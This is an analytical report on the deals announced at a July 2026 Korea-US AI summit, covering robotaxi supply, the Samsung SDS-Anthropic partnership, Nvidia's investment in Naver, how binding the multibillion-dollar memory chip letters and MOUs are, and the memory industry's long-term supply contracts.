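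The best available figure for that volume, 50,000 cars by 2028, dates from February 2026. Hyundai was reportedly planning to supply cars worth up to $2.5 billion, or $50,000 each, according to S&P Global's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028*. *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* (Popa, 2026) reports that Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, later spoke only of "tens of thousands" of cars.

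Waymo's fleet would have to grow more than tenfold to use 50,000 more cars. In September it had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 US cities and was also buying another robotaxi, the Ojai, whose bodies come from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Unlike the Ojai, a car built in Georgia doesn't require Waymo to import the body from China and pay tariffs on it.

Even the full $2.5 billion, about 3.7 trillion won, would equal less than 4 percent of Hyundai's revenue in the first half of 2026. But the orders would help fill a factory while Americans are buying fewer electric cars than carmakers had planned for. Muñoz said the robotaxi business was already profitable, although Waymo had apparently received only test cars by then. He may have been including the cars that Hyundai builds for Motional.

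Hyundai had promised the first regular deliveries for the fourth quarter of 2026. On October 1, Muñoz told the Korean news site iNews24 that deliveries had begun "this quarter". The fourth quarter had started that day, so he may have meant late September. He did not say how many cars had been delivered, and it is unclear whether Waymo's passengers were riding in them by December.

Hyundai wants to build autonomous vehicles for more companies like Waymo. It plans to expand this contract manufacturing, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor to launch more than 100 new models by 2030* (2026), and expects its Waymo cars to support robotaxi services outside the United States as early as 2027. Europe could take only a small part of the planned volume at first because, as Popa notes, the only EU-wide approval route limits each type of fully automated car to 1,500 a year, though individual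 countries can approve more for their own roads.

On December 2, Hyundai's Motional began a commercial service in Las Vegas through Uber, using driverless Ioniq 5s, as Nam (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*. Hyundai therefore competes with Waymo in robotaxi services while building cars for it. This could make Waymo cautious about depending on Hyundai, though Motional is still much the smaller company. Hyundai's chairman, Chung Euisun, thinks the group needs two years to catch up with the leaders in autonomous driving.

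### Claude for Samsung and other Korean companies

Samsung SDS and Anthropic signed a strategic partnership agreement at the summit. Samsung SDS installs and runs software for other companies, and under the agreement it will do this for Korean businesses that want to use Claude. Anthropic opened its Seoul office only in June, so a local partner with existing customers should help it expand faster.

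A bank that wanted Claude to check loan documents, for example, could first ask Samsung SDS for a proof of concept, a small trial on the bank's own work. If the trial went well, Samsung SDS would connect Claude to the bank's systems and provide technical support. Samsung SDS will train "Applied AI Engineers" to do this work. The two companies also plan joint marketing and may invest together in new businesses.

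The agreements set no public targets for sales, engineers or investment. The only large number in the announcement is the count of employees who can use Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations: roughly 70,000 at 20 Samsung companies. But Samsung SDS was already providing this access when it announced the agreement. Anthropic (2026) had reported in June that Samsung SDS was bringing Claude to employees across Samsung Electronics.

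Samsung SDS first tried Claude with its own staff, who exchanged more than a million messages with it in the first few weeks. Nearly half of the active users started using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That experience will be useful when Samsung SDS has to support Claude elsewhere, but it gives little indication of what outside customers will pay.

The partnership does not appear to be exclusive. Samsung SDS also works with OpenAI and Google Cloud, and offers ChatGPT and Gemini to Samsung companies (Kim Hyun-ah, 2026, *Samsung SDS Partners with Anthropic to Expand 'Claude'*). By March 2026, it had more than ten customers for ChatGPT Enterprise, including the metals company Korea Zinc. Anthropic is also working with LG's software company, LG CNS, which is introducing Claude across LG Group.

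Samsung SDS's ChatGPT business is probably the best guide to what the Claude agreement could become. Samsung SDS seems able to find Korean companies willing to pay for AI software, but it could also recommend a model from one of Anthropic's competitors to them. Neither Samsung SDS nor Anthropic appears to have named an outside customer gained through the agreement by early December.

This business is separate from Anthropic's plan for a data center with SK Telecom. Claude can serve Korean customers from existing data centers, so Samsung SDS doesn't have to wait for a new one.

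### Nvidia's university laboratories

Nvidia has two projects with KAIST, one on language and the other on movement.

The first is a joint laboratory at KAIST's graduate school of AI in Seoul. Its researchers will develop AI agents suited to the Korean language and Korean industry, using Nvidia's freely available Nemotron models and computing power from Nvidia's cloud partners. Nvidia's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* describes a multi-year commitment to fund and train Korean researchers but gives no amount.

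*Nvidia, KAIST tackle Korean AI's data shortage* (Jie, 2026) reports that the laboratory has since announced its first large product, a set of at least a million Korean-language samples for training AI, which Nvidia and KAIST plan to publish in 2027. Developers outside the laboratory could also use the samples, so publishing them may help more people than a single Korean model would.

A million samples will not be enough to train a large language model from scratch. If each had 1,000 words, they would total a billion words, while developers of leading models train on trillions. Carefully chosen samples could still improve an existing model's Korean. EconoTimes' *Nvidia-KAIST Lab Sets 2027 Goal for Korean AI Training Data* (2026) reports that the head of the laboratory, Kim Hyun-woo, also put quality first and said the initial release would not close the gap in Korean training data.

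The second project is a center for physical AI with KAIST's mechanical engineering department. Researchers there have collected data on how people walk, balance and use force, partly from wearable robots. They now want to train a model to predict and generate human movements. A wearable robot with such a model might detect that its user is about to stand up, and start helping in time.

Nvidia will contribute technical advice, developer support and teaching, according to *KAIST-엔비디아, 피지컬 AI 테크놀로지센터 설립* (정, 2026). A steering committee will review the research every six months. The first group of student ambassadors, who will work on projects with Nvidia's experts, will have five to ten members. The program is small, but its research goal is clearer than that of most of the summit's partnerships.

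Seoul National University's center is at an earlier stage. It would cover large AI models, faster computing, physical AI and AI for science, which is broad enough to include much of the university's AI research. Nvidia and the university also plan to train specialists. But they are still exploring how to expand the computing power available for large projects, according to *엔비디아, 서울대와 AI 기술센터 설립…피지컬 AI 인재 키운다* (송, 2026). The added computing power may matter most to the researchers, since they can already download Nvidia's open models without a partnership.

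### The pension fund and American venture capital

On July 25, the National Pension Service, which invests Koreans' retirement savings, signed separate MOUs with Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Khosla Ventures, General Catalyst, New Enterprise Associates and Lightspeed Venture Partners. These firms invest in young companies, mostly with money from large institutions such as pension funds. The six together manage about $313 billion, according to *국민연금, 실리콘밸리 대표 벤처캐피털 6개사와 투자협력 MOU* (배, 2026).

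Under the MOUs, money could flow in either direction. The pension fund could invest in the American firms' funds, which would then buy shares in start-ups anywhere in the world, or the firms could put more of their existing money into Korean start-ups. The Korean government emphasized the second possibility. The Ministry of SMEs and Startups said the partners would work together to identify promising Korean companies (Jung, 2026, *Government Strengthens Investment Cooperation With Silicon Valley VCs*).

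The next planned step is for the pension fund to write a detailed plan for investing in overseas venture capital firms, according to Wowtale's *Silicon Valley's Top VCs Gather with President Lee* (2026). These investments would send Korean money abroad without bringing foreign money into Korea, although the fund may well earn good returns and its relationships with the firms could help Korean founders get meetings with them.

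Even a small share of the assets that the six firms manage could matter to Korean start-ups. One percent would be about $3 billion, nearly a third of the $9.6 billion in venture investment that Korea recorded in 2025. But much of the firms' money is already invested in other companies, and they did not promise a specific amount.

The pension fund does not appear to have announced an investment under the MOUs by early December. If the American firms invest more in Korea, it will be hard to know how much the MOUs contributed, because some of the firms were already active there. Andreessen Horowitz had backed more than 20 Korean companies and set up an office in Korea, and New Enterprise Associates had invested in the Korean AI start-up Twelve Labs.

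## What the documents signed in July oblige the parties to do

Kim told reporters after the summit that the chip agreements were "advance orders" and "not an investment". They were not an investment, because none of the buyers promised to put money into a Korean chipmaker or its factories. But the documents the companies are known to have signed that day commit them to less than advance orders would.

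The Korea Herald quotes Kim describing the agreements as a promise by the buyers: "If you produce the memory chips, we will purchase them". He also said that Korean companies had won long-term supply contracts and could now plan production with more stability. Yet at the same briefing he said that the companies had "agreed to pursue" this cooperation, which doesn't mean that they have bought anything yet.

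To decide whether Nvidia had broken an order, a court would need to know how many chips Nvidia had promised to buy, when, and at what price or under what pricing rule. The companies published none of these terms for any of the chip deals.

The difference matters most to SK hynix, which has to pay for new plants years before it can sell chips from them. Suppose Nvidia planned to buy $80 billion of memory a year but needed only half of that in 2029. Under a firm purchase contract, Nvidia would have to buy the full amount anyway or compensate SK hynix. Under a letter of intent, it could probably order less, and SK hynix would have idle machines.

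### The wording of the chip agreements

SK and Nvidia announced "plans" for a partnership of more than $500 billion and said in their press release that they had signed letters of intent "to formalize the agreement". Since there is more than one letter, SK Telecom's data centers and SK hynix's memory may be covered separately. The companies did not publish the letters, which may contain firmer terms, but companies that had agreed on quantities would normally have called the result a contract.

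The release, as NVIDIA published it, ends with a warning from SK hynix that no part of the release should be relied upon in connection with "any contract, commitment, or investment decision". SK hynix had a particular reason to be careful, since it had filed a prospectus for its American share listing earlier that month. Companies attach similar notices to news of firm contracts, so the notice alone proves little about the letters. But it would make it harder for an investor who bought SK hynix shares because of the $500 billion to argue later that the company had promised that amount.

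Samsung and Broadcom were even more cautious. According to Samsung, they "plan to pursue a strategic collaboration" in memory supply and expect the whole collaboration "to be estimated at more than $200 billion". They reported only the signing of the MOU as complete.

Microsoft's agreement with SK hynix is the weakest of the three. If the companies only agreed to explore ways of supplying server memory, as Nam and Lee report, either could do so and then decide against it without breaking the agreement.

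Letters of intent and MOUs can still have some legal force. They may include a duty to negotiate in good faith, and some American courts have awarded damages against companies that broke such a duty. Korean courts can also award damages when a company leads another to expect a contract and then breaks off talks without good reason. Under either rule, Nvidia could owe damages if it walked away from SK hynix in bad faith, but it would not normally be forced to make $500 billion in purchases.

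Under the published wording, SK hynix and Samsung are as free as their customers and could sell the same memory to another buyer that offered more. For now, the memory shortage probably gives the two sides a stronger reason to keep trading than the July documents do.

### How much was binding on the day

The table sorts the agreements by what the companies and public bodies had committed to when they announced them. Agreements without a stated value are in the last row, whatever their legal form, because they can't be included in a total.

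| Class | Agreements | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed | Nvidia's purchase of Naver shares, subject to conditions | $1 billion |
| Contract to buy | None published | None |
| Stated intention | SK Group and Nvidia (LOI) | More than $500 billion |
| Stated intention | SK Group and other memory buyers (form not published) | Slightly less than $250 billion |
| Stated intention | Samsung and Broadcom (MOU) | More than $200 billion |
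| Stated intention | Brookfield and Naver (nonbinding term sheet) | Up to $9 billion |
| No value given | SK hynix and Microsoft; SK Telecom with Anthropic and with Amazon Web Services; Hyundai with Nvidia and with Waymo; Samsung SDS and Anthropic; Nvidia's two university partnerships; the science ministry and AMD; the National Pension Service and six venture capital firms | None |

Companies had therefore committed at most $1 billion of investment on July 24, or about 0.1 percent of the combined $960 billion for the chip deals and Naver's project. That $1 billion is not part of the $950 billion total, none of which was a binding investment.

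Some of the $250 billion that the table lists as intention may be binding purchases. If SK's $750 billion includes its existing long-term agreements, or the supply deal with Anthropic that Amodei mentioned, some of that $250 billion belongs in the second row.

Some agreements in the last row also build on older arrangements, such as Hyundai's with Waymo and SK Telecom's with Amazon Web Services. Samsung SDS and Anthropic signed a partnership contract in July that may well oblige them to train engineers or share marketing costs. But obligations like these don't require a company to buy anything, and none of these partners announced a new purchase with a price.

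### Nvidia's share purchase

Jensen Huang and Naver's chairman, Lee Hae-jin, signed an investment agreement at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara on the day of the summit. Naver filed the terms with the Korean stock exchange the following Monday, July 27. According to The Investor's *Nvidia to become No. 3 shareholder as Naver pursues Brookfield-arranged financing*, Nvidia would buy 7,241,564 new shares at 204,500 won each, about 1.4 percent below Friday's closing price, and pay by October 30. The purchase comes to 1.48 trillion won.

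Nvidia agreed to pay the $1 billion only if Naver first secured at least $9 billion of committed financing from others and the usual closing conditions were met. Once those conditions were met, Nvidia would have to pay, whereas it could probably still change its mind about the memory it discussed with SK hynix.

Naver's shares rose by more than 10 percent on July 27, before the conditions had been met, Reuters reported. They closed 8.43 percent higher at 225,000 won, according to Lee (2026), in *NVIDIA Becomes Naver’s Third-Largest Shareholder… Forms Strategic Alliance Through AI Factory Stake*. With about 154 million shares outstanding, the rise added roughly 2.7 trillion won to Naver's market value, almost twice what Nvidia had agreed to pay. Investors were presumably also counting on Brookfield's money, which was much less certain.

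Nvidia paid slightly late. The money arrived on November 6, as 정 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로*. Naver had set that date on October 30, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia to make $1 bil. investment in Naver next week* (2026).

| | Filing of July 27 | Payment of November 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in dollars | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Price per share | 204,500 won | 204,500 won |
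| Amount in won | 1.48 trillion | 1.34 trillion |
| New shares | 7,241,564 | 6,558,435 |
| Nvidia's stake in Naver | About 4.5% | About 4.13% |

Nvidia received 9 percent fewer shares because the companies had fixed the investment in dollars and the share price in won. Naver's filing used a rate of about 1,481 won to the dollar in July, but by November the rate was about 1,341, so Naver received about 140 billion won less than the amount in its filing.

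Naver received 204,500 won per share for 6,558,435 shares, so anyone can calculate the exact total. The chip announcements lack these kinds of details, so nobody outside the companies can do the same calculation for the memory in SK's $750 billion.

### Brookfield's $9 billion offer

Brookfield signed only a nonbinding term sheet. The presidential office nevertheless described Brookfield's part as an infrastructure supply contract, according to *靑 "삼성·SK, 9500억달러 반도체 협력"...한미 'AI 혈맹' 구축* (송, 2026).

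Naver may have been the source of the mistake. Naver, NVIDIA and Brookfield stated in their joint announcement that the term sheet was nonbinding, but the same announcement quotes Lee Hae-jin referring to "our infrastructure supply agreement with Brookfield". On stage at the summit, Lee presented the whole $10 billion as money that NVIDIA and Brookfield had already agreed to invest "in our company" (Choi, 2026, *Lee Hae-jin says NVIDIA and Brookfield will invest $10 billion in Naver*).

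Naver was much more careful in its stock exchange filing three days later. It said it had chosen Brookfield as its exclusive preferred negotiating partner and that the two were still working toward a formal contract. It called the $9 billion a projection through 2028 and had not decided how much of its own money to add. The filing deserves more weight than the speech because the exchange can penalize a company for misleading disclosures.

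"Supply" was a reasonable word for the plan, since Naver would rent computing power from a Brookfield company instead of buying the equipment. But Brookfield would receive no Naver shares under this arrangement, so it would not be investing "in our company" in the sense that Nvidia was.

Naver's July deal did not become a contract until the formal agreement of October 27 that 김 describes. Before then, Naver had probably accepted at least one restriction, since a company that names an exclusive negotiating partner usually agrees not to seek better offers for a while.

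In the Brookfield case, the companies plainly disclosed the document's legal status, but the presidential office still presented it as something firmer. The office may have done the same with the chip deals when Kim described a letter of intent and an MOU as "advance orders". But Naver's deal became a contract within about three months, so a nonbinding document can be a first step taken in good faith.

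### When companies must disclose a supply contract

Stock exchange disclosure rules also help distinguish contracts from plans. The Korea Exchange requires companies on its main board to report any single sales or supply contract worth at least 5 percent of the previous year's revenue, or 2.5 percent for companies with assets of 2 trillion won or more. Based on 2025 revenue of about 334 trillion won for Samsung and 97 trillion won for SK hynix, Samsung must report contracts of at least roughly 8.3 trillion won ($5.7 billion), and SK hynix those of at least roughly 2.4 trillion won ($1.7 billion).

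For example, on July 28, 2025, Samsung reported an order worth 22.8 trillion won ($16.5 billion), or 7.6 percent of its 2024 revenue, running until the end of 2033. It described the customer only as a large global company, because the exchange lets companies withhold commercially sensitive details. Elon Musk then revealed on X that the customer was Tesla and wrote that the amount was a minimum.

| | Tesla, July 2025 | Broadcom, July 2026 |
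|---|---|---|
| Document | Supply contract | MOU |
| Value | $16.5 billion, a minimum according to Musk | More than $200 billion, estimated |
| Work covered | Chip manufacturing | Memory and chip manufacturing |
| Period | To the end of 2033 | To 2030 |
| Must Samsung report it as a supply contract? | Yes | No |

The Broadcom agreement's stated value is about twelve times as large, and 35 times the size at which Samsung has to report a contract. But the rule applies only when a company concludes a contract, so Samsung did not have to report the MOU as one, and SK hynix did not have to report its letter of intent with Nvidia as one. If either had been the firm order that Kim described, with a stated amount, the company would have had to report it, because the amount would have been far above the threshold.

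Under the 2026 threshold, a real order from Broadcom would require a filing if it reached $5.7 billion, about 3 percent of the $200 billion. The threshold will rise sharply in 2027 because Samsung's revenue has grown so much in 2026. Broadcom could also place many smaller orders that each stay below the threshold.

American companies report under a looser standard. They must file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days of signing a material contract outside the ordinary course of business. When the Securities and Exchange Commission expanded this rule in 2004, it considered covering nonbinding letters of intent but decided against it. Nvidia and Broadcom therefore had no duty to report the July chip documents on a Form 8-K.

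Nvidia might not file an 8-K even for a firm memory contract, because buying memory is part of its ordinary business. The main exception is a contract on which a company's business substantially depends. Nvidia's quarterly reports may be more useful, since they give a total for the supplies and manufacturing capacity it has committed to buy. A large new contract with SK hynix should raise that total, but Nvidia does not break it down by supplier.

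SK hynix faces a different American rule because it is a foreign company. Once its shares are listed in the United States, it has to give American investors the important information it publishes in Korea, so its American filings would mostly repeat its Korean ones.

Naver's filing on the first trading day after the summit is the clearest case of a July deal being reported to the exchange. It concerned new shares rather than a supply contract, so a different rule applied. The Investor's report on that filing described the SK and Samsung deals as a letter of intent and a supply arrangement, and mentioned no filing for either. This is only weak evidence that neither company had filed, because the report was mainly about Naver. Samsung said five days after the summit that it was still in talks with Broadcom, which is better evidence that there was no manufacturing contract to report at that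 point. Only the exchange's records could show whether Samsung or SK hynix reported a related supply contract later.

### Too large, or too certain?

The $950 billion figure could be inflated because companies want to buy less than that, or because they want to buy that much but have not promised to.

Some of the amounts are hard to reconcile with past purchases and market forecasts, and the $950 billion total may count some memory twice. But Samsung estimated its deal at more than the $200 billion Kim counted, and Chey thought Nvidia's forecast could soon prove too low. If the shortage lasts and prices stay high, the buyers could spend more than the total.

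The second objection is much stronger. Lee called the package an investment initiative, and Kim called the chip deals orders. Kim reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, titled his Facebook post about the summit dinner "The Most Valuable Dinner and a 1,375 Trillion Won Pledge". Each description implies that someone had taken on an obligation. Abroad, The Next Web corrected this for the Samsung deal by describing it as a statement of intent.

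Some critics in Korea also objected that the government was taking credit for the companies' work, comparing it to someone who puts a spoon on a table that others have set. Ha Joon-kyung, the presidential secretary for economic growth, responded on SBS radio on July 27. He agreed that private companies were in the lead but said the projects were too large for them to carry out individually (최, 2026, *靑 “美 샌프란시스코 AI 협력, 정부 없이는 불가능”…'숟가락론' 반박*). He said the government had connected the companies and laid the national groundwork.

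Ha's argument is more convincing for data centers than for memory. A gigawatt site needs permits and a connection to the power grid, and Amodei asked Lee in person for help with approvals. But Nvidia and SK hynix had announced a long-term memory partnership in June, almost seven weeks before the summit. Nvidia was already a major SK hynix customer, so the companies did not need the government to introduce them. The government may still have helped with the timing, since a summit gives companies a reason to finish talks by a set date and put a figure on their deals.

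Ha's reply also doesn't answer the objection about certainty. The government could have been essential to the talks without making their results more binding. And if the companies need the state to carry out projects of this size, their plans also depend on power lines and permits that no Korean agency promised in the July company agreements.

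## Long-term supply contracts since July and what enforces them

SK hynix and Samsung had signed 24 long-term agreements (LTAs) by the end of October 2026. These agreements oblige customers to buy memory, which none of the chip documents announced in San Francisco is known to do. Neither company has published an LTA, but both have described some of the terms to investors.

### How an LTA works

Memory makers have often had to plan around customers' nonbinding forecasts, and SK hynix still buys most of its raw materials on that basis, according to its prospectus. By April 2026, customers had become more worried about getting enough memory than about its price, the company's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors (Digital Today). That made them willing to accept stricter contracts. SK hynix was then reviewing new kinds of agreement, but in May it declined to give The Korea Times details.

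The contracts that followed work roughly like this:

1. The buyer and the memory maker agree on a quantity. The maker reserves that part of its future output, and the buyer promises to purchase it.
2. They set the length of the contract, usually five years at SK hynix.
3. They agree on a price range. The price follows the market inside the range but cannot leave it, so the buyer pays at least the lower limit even when memory is cheaper elsewhere.
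4. The buyer pays a deposit, which the maker holds as security.
5. The buyer orders against the reserved quantity, and the maker delivers.
6. If the buyer withdraws or takes too little, the maker can keep some or all of the deposit. It may also be able to claim more, depending on the contract.

On October 28, SK hynix confirmed the five-year term, the price range and the deposits, as 권 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. In July it had also mentioned purchase commitments for long-term volumes, according to Money Today. It does not appear to have disclosed the size of the deposits, the price limits, or what a customer would owe beyond the deposit.

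Its American competitor Micron has disclosed more about the last two. *Five-Year Memory Chip Contract to Boost Revenue Stability* (Kim and Song, 2026) reports that Micron uses "take-or-pay" clauses, which require a customer to pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't use it. Micron also says that its gross margin at the contracts' minimum price would be higher than in the best quarter of any past cycle.

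### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a cloud company signs a five-year LTA for 10 million server memory modules a year. The market price is $900 per module, and the agreed range is $600 to $1,000. The company pays a deposit of $3 billion, which is 10 percent of the least it could owe over the five years. The memory maker will return the deposit at the end of the contract.

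After two years the market price falls and stays low. The company still has to buy 30 million modules. It can keep paying the contract price, or give up the deposit and buy the same modules on the open market.

| Market price | Contract price | Extra cost of staying | Deposit lost by leaving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $700 | None | $3 billion | Stay |
| $550 | $600 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Stay |
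| $500 | $600 | $3 billion | $3 billion | No difference |
| $450 | $600 | $4.5 billion | $3 billion | Leave |
| $300 | $600 | $9 billion | $3 billion | Leave |

The deposit keeps the buyer in the contract until the market price falls $100 below the lower limit. If the price falls further, leaving is cheaper unless the memory maker can claim more than the deposit. Under a take-or-pay clause, the buyer would owe $18 billion for the remaining modules whether or not it took them, so it would gain nothing by leaving if a court enforced the clause.

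The fall from $900 to $300 in the $300 row would only undo a year's price rise. By Gartner's forecast, ordinary DRAM roughly tripled in price in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the hypothetical module would lose that whole gain. A high price floor like Micron's protects the seller's profit in a mild downturn, but it gives buyers a stronger reason to leave the contract in one that severe.

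How well a deposit enforces a contract also depends heavily on when the buyer pays it. Samsung had received only about a quarter of its agreed advance payments by early August, according to Kim and Song. If the buyer in the example had paid only a quarter, it would stand to lose $750 million instead of $3 billion, and leaving would save it money once the price fell below $575. The memory maker would have to sue for the rest.

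At $450 the two companies would probably renegotiate. If the seller cut its price to $550, the buyer would spend $16.5 billion on the remaining modules, the same as if it forfeited the deposit and bought elsewhere. The seller would avoid finding new customers for 30 million modules during a glut.

The deposit does not protect the buyer if prices rise. At a market price of $1,300, the memory maker would give up $300 on every module it delivered under the contract, so it might be tempted to serve other customers first. The buyer would need its own remedy for late or missing deliveries, and neither Korean company appears to have described one.

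### The October disclosures

| | SK hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of July | Talks concluded with more than ten customers | Five contracts signed, five close to signing |
| End of October | 14 contracts signed | Ten signed, ten more in negotiation |
| Share of capacity | More than half of 2027 and 2028 | 60 to 70 percent of 2030, as a target |
| Usual length | Five years | Several years |
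| Price | Market price within an agreed range | Not given |
| Customers named | None | None |

Neither company linked these contracts to the San Francisco figures, so it is impossible to say how much of the $950 billion, if any, the LTAs cover.

The timing suggests some overlap between these contracts and the summit deals. Five days after the summit, SK hynix had already finished talks with most of its 14 customers, so those talks must have been far along when Lee met the American executives. The amounts are also compatible. At third-quarter prices and the late-October exchange rate, half of SK hynix's output would sell for about $158 billion a year, close to the $150 billion a year that SK's $750 billion implies. The match may be a coincidence, though, because the one-half share covers only 2027 and 2028 and includes customers that had nothing to do with the summit.

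SK hynix says its output is practically sold out through 2029, but that includes deals still under negotiation. Signed contracts leave up to half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 for those deals and for shorter ones. The company did not publish the share it had contracted for 2029. Some customers are already asking to extend their contracts beyond five years.

Reporters disagreed about who the 14 customers are. Nam writes that all of them are large cloud companies, but according to 권, SK hynix said only that the 14 include such companies. Nvidia, the largest buyer in the San Francisco package, is not mainly a cloud company, so if Nam were right, it would probably have no LTA with SK hynix.

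Samsung's 60 to 70 percent is a target for 2030, and the company did not publish the share it had already contracted. *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung said in October that reaching the target looked more likely. Some of the ten customers with contracts were close to agreeing on extensions. Others wanted more memory during the years their contracts already covered, but Samsung said it had little to spare.

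Samsung's prospective customers include cloud companies, server makers and chip designers, as well as companies in phones, car electronics and network equipment, according to 김 (2026), in *삼성 “메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. A carmaker's contract would count toward Samsung's target but would have no connection with the July deals.

Buyers sign long-term contracts to secure their supply, and memory makers sign them to reduce the risk of building unneeded plants, as 박 and 박 (2026) explain in *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판..10개사와 메모리 LTA 협상"(종합)*. When the shortage ends, buyers will have less reason to want these contracts and memory makers will have more.

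### What SK hynix told American investors

SK hynix made its sales sound much less secure in its July 6 prospectus than on its October call. It wrote that it typically settles quantities and prices with customers "at the time of purchase", and that key customers may buy less, delay or cancel orders, or stop doing business with it at any time.

Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over undisclosed ones. The passage may also describe how SK hynix sold its memory before the new contracts took effect, though it may still apply in part. A long-term agreement could reserve a quantity for five years and leave the exact price and products to later orders, which would fit SK hynix's practice of settling HBM terms a year at a time.

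SK hynix also warned that customers may be ordering early because they fear a shortage, and that real demand "may be lower than current order trends suggest". A deposit under an LTA should discourage some of this, since a customer that orders more than it needs has to pay a larger deposit. It would not help if customers sincerely overestimate how much memory they will need.

### Nvidia's purchase commitments

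Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity grew almost eightfold in a year.

| End of Nvidia's quarter | Commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first figure is from Boardroom Alpha, the next two are from Jon Peddie Research, and the last is from Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia may have changed what it includes in these figures over the year, but the trend is too steep for that to explain much of it. Shilov also gives a total of $540 billion, but this covers commitments to both suppliers and customers, not just orders for parts.

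Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the rise in the company's supply commitments to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement". The Yonhap report by 정 (2026), *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, attributes the rise mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. This is the best evidence that Nvidia is one of SK hynix's 14 customers.

Nvidia's July quarter ended on July 26, two days after the summit. If the $279 billion was the total on that date, Nvidia added $160 billion of commitments that quarter and must have agreed to most of it before the summit. Kim's description of the chip deals as "advance orders" may therefore have been partly right about Nvidia's purchases, though not about the letters of intent he was presenting.

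Nvidia's commitments are still well short of the July figures. They total $390 billion, slightly less than the $400 billion of memory estimated earlier for its partnership with SK hynix, and that total also covers Samsung, Micron and the foundries that make Nvidia's processors. If three quarters of the total is for memory and SK hynix has half of that, both of which are guesses, Nvidia has committed about $146 billion to SK hynix, or a little over a third of the $400 billion.

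Some of the $390 billion may also be flexible. Nvidia has told investors in past annual reports that certain supply agreements let it cancel, reschedule or adjust its requirements before it places firm orders. But it can still lose money on its commitments. In early 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations when the US government began to require export licenses for the H20, a chip the company had designed for China.

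Broadcom's commitments are harder to determine. Samsung had signed LTAs with its five largest data center customers by early August, and it says chip designers are among the AI companies that want one. Broadcom could belong to either group, but Samsung and Broadcom do not appear to have announced a contract. An LTA would cover only memory, so the manufacturing that makes Samsung's deal with Broadcom unusual would need a separate contract.

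### What happened in earlier downturns

Large technology companies also rushed to sign LTAs during the memory boom of 2017 and 2018. Kim and Song report that when these companies had too much stock in the second half of 2018, they fell behind on the agreed purchases. Memory prices dropped sharply in 2019 despite the contracts.

The downturn of 2022 and 2023 is a less direct test because SK hynix typically agreed on quantities only at the time of purchase, but it shows how large a loss the new contracts would have to prevent. SK hynix's revenue fell to 32.8 trillion won in 2023, less than a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It could not cut costs to match because it had to keep spending on plants and research to stay competitive.

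AMD and GlobalFoundries reduced a firmer contract during a slump in 2012 but kept it in force. AMD had promised to buy a certain volume of wafers from GlobalFoundries, the manufacturer that took over AMD's factories in 2009. When demand for personal computers fell, GlobalFoundries waived part of AMD's take-or-pay obligation in return for $320 million. AMD presumably paid because that was cheaper than taking wafers it could not use, and GlobalFoundries received some payment for its reserved capacity without losing a major customer.

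The wafers were for processors, and the two companies were unusually close, so the case is only a rough guide to memory contracts. Still, Kim and Song expect something similar in the next memory downturn. They think renegotiation of the current LTAs will be inevitable, and that memory makers will share part of the loss, postpone deliveries or lower their prices. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, told them that the contracts have limited legal force and that two to three years would be a better length than five.

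SK hynix would find it hard to sue its largest customers. The two largest brought in 27 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and a customer that lost a lawsuit could give its next order to Samsung or Micron. A deposit is more useful than a claim for damages because the memory maker already has the money, and the customer would have to sue to get it back.

Memory buyers have long paid in advance for this reason. In 2005 Apple agreed to prepay $1.25 billion to five makers of flash memory, which stores data permanently, and secured large quantities for the iPod before its competitors could. Kim Yang-paeng, of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics & Trade, wants memory makers to rely more on prepayment, minimum volumes and price limits.

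Hsiao (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that the memory industry's boom and bust pattern is giving way, at least for now, to something closer to a contracted business. The 2026 contracts seem much stronger than those of 2018 because buyers have put down money. But they could also make a slump worse. Memory makers normally respond to a glut by cutting production, and they can't cut output they have promised to deliver. If they then move spare AI capacity to ordinary memory, prices there will fall too. The wider the gap between market and contract prices, the more customers will want to renegotiate.

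### The fall in chip shares

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending, as Reuters reported in November in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

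No buyer appears to have canceled or reduced an LTA by early December. This is only mildly reassuring, because the main disclosures came too early to show any effect from the stock market's decline. SK hynix and Samsung described their contracts on October 28 and 29, before the worst day of the decline on November 5, and Nvidia's $390 billion is the total as of October 25, when its quarter ended. Customers would also be unlikely to abandon a five-year contract after two bad months on the stock market while memory was still scarce.

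Nvidia's later actions are more informative. It paid Naver $1 billion for its shares on November 6, and on November 17 it raised its sales forecast for its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. Nvidia is unlikely to have raised that forecast if it expected its customers to pull back.

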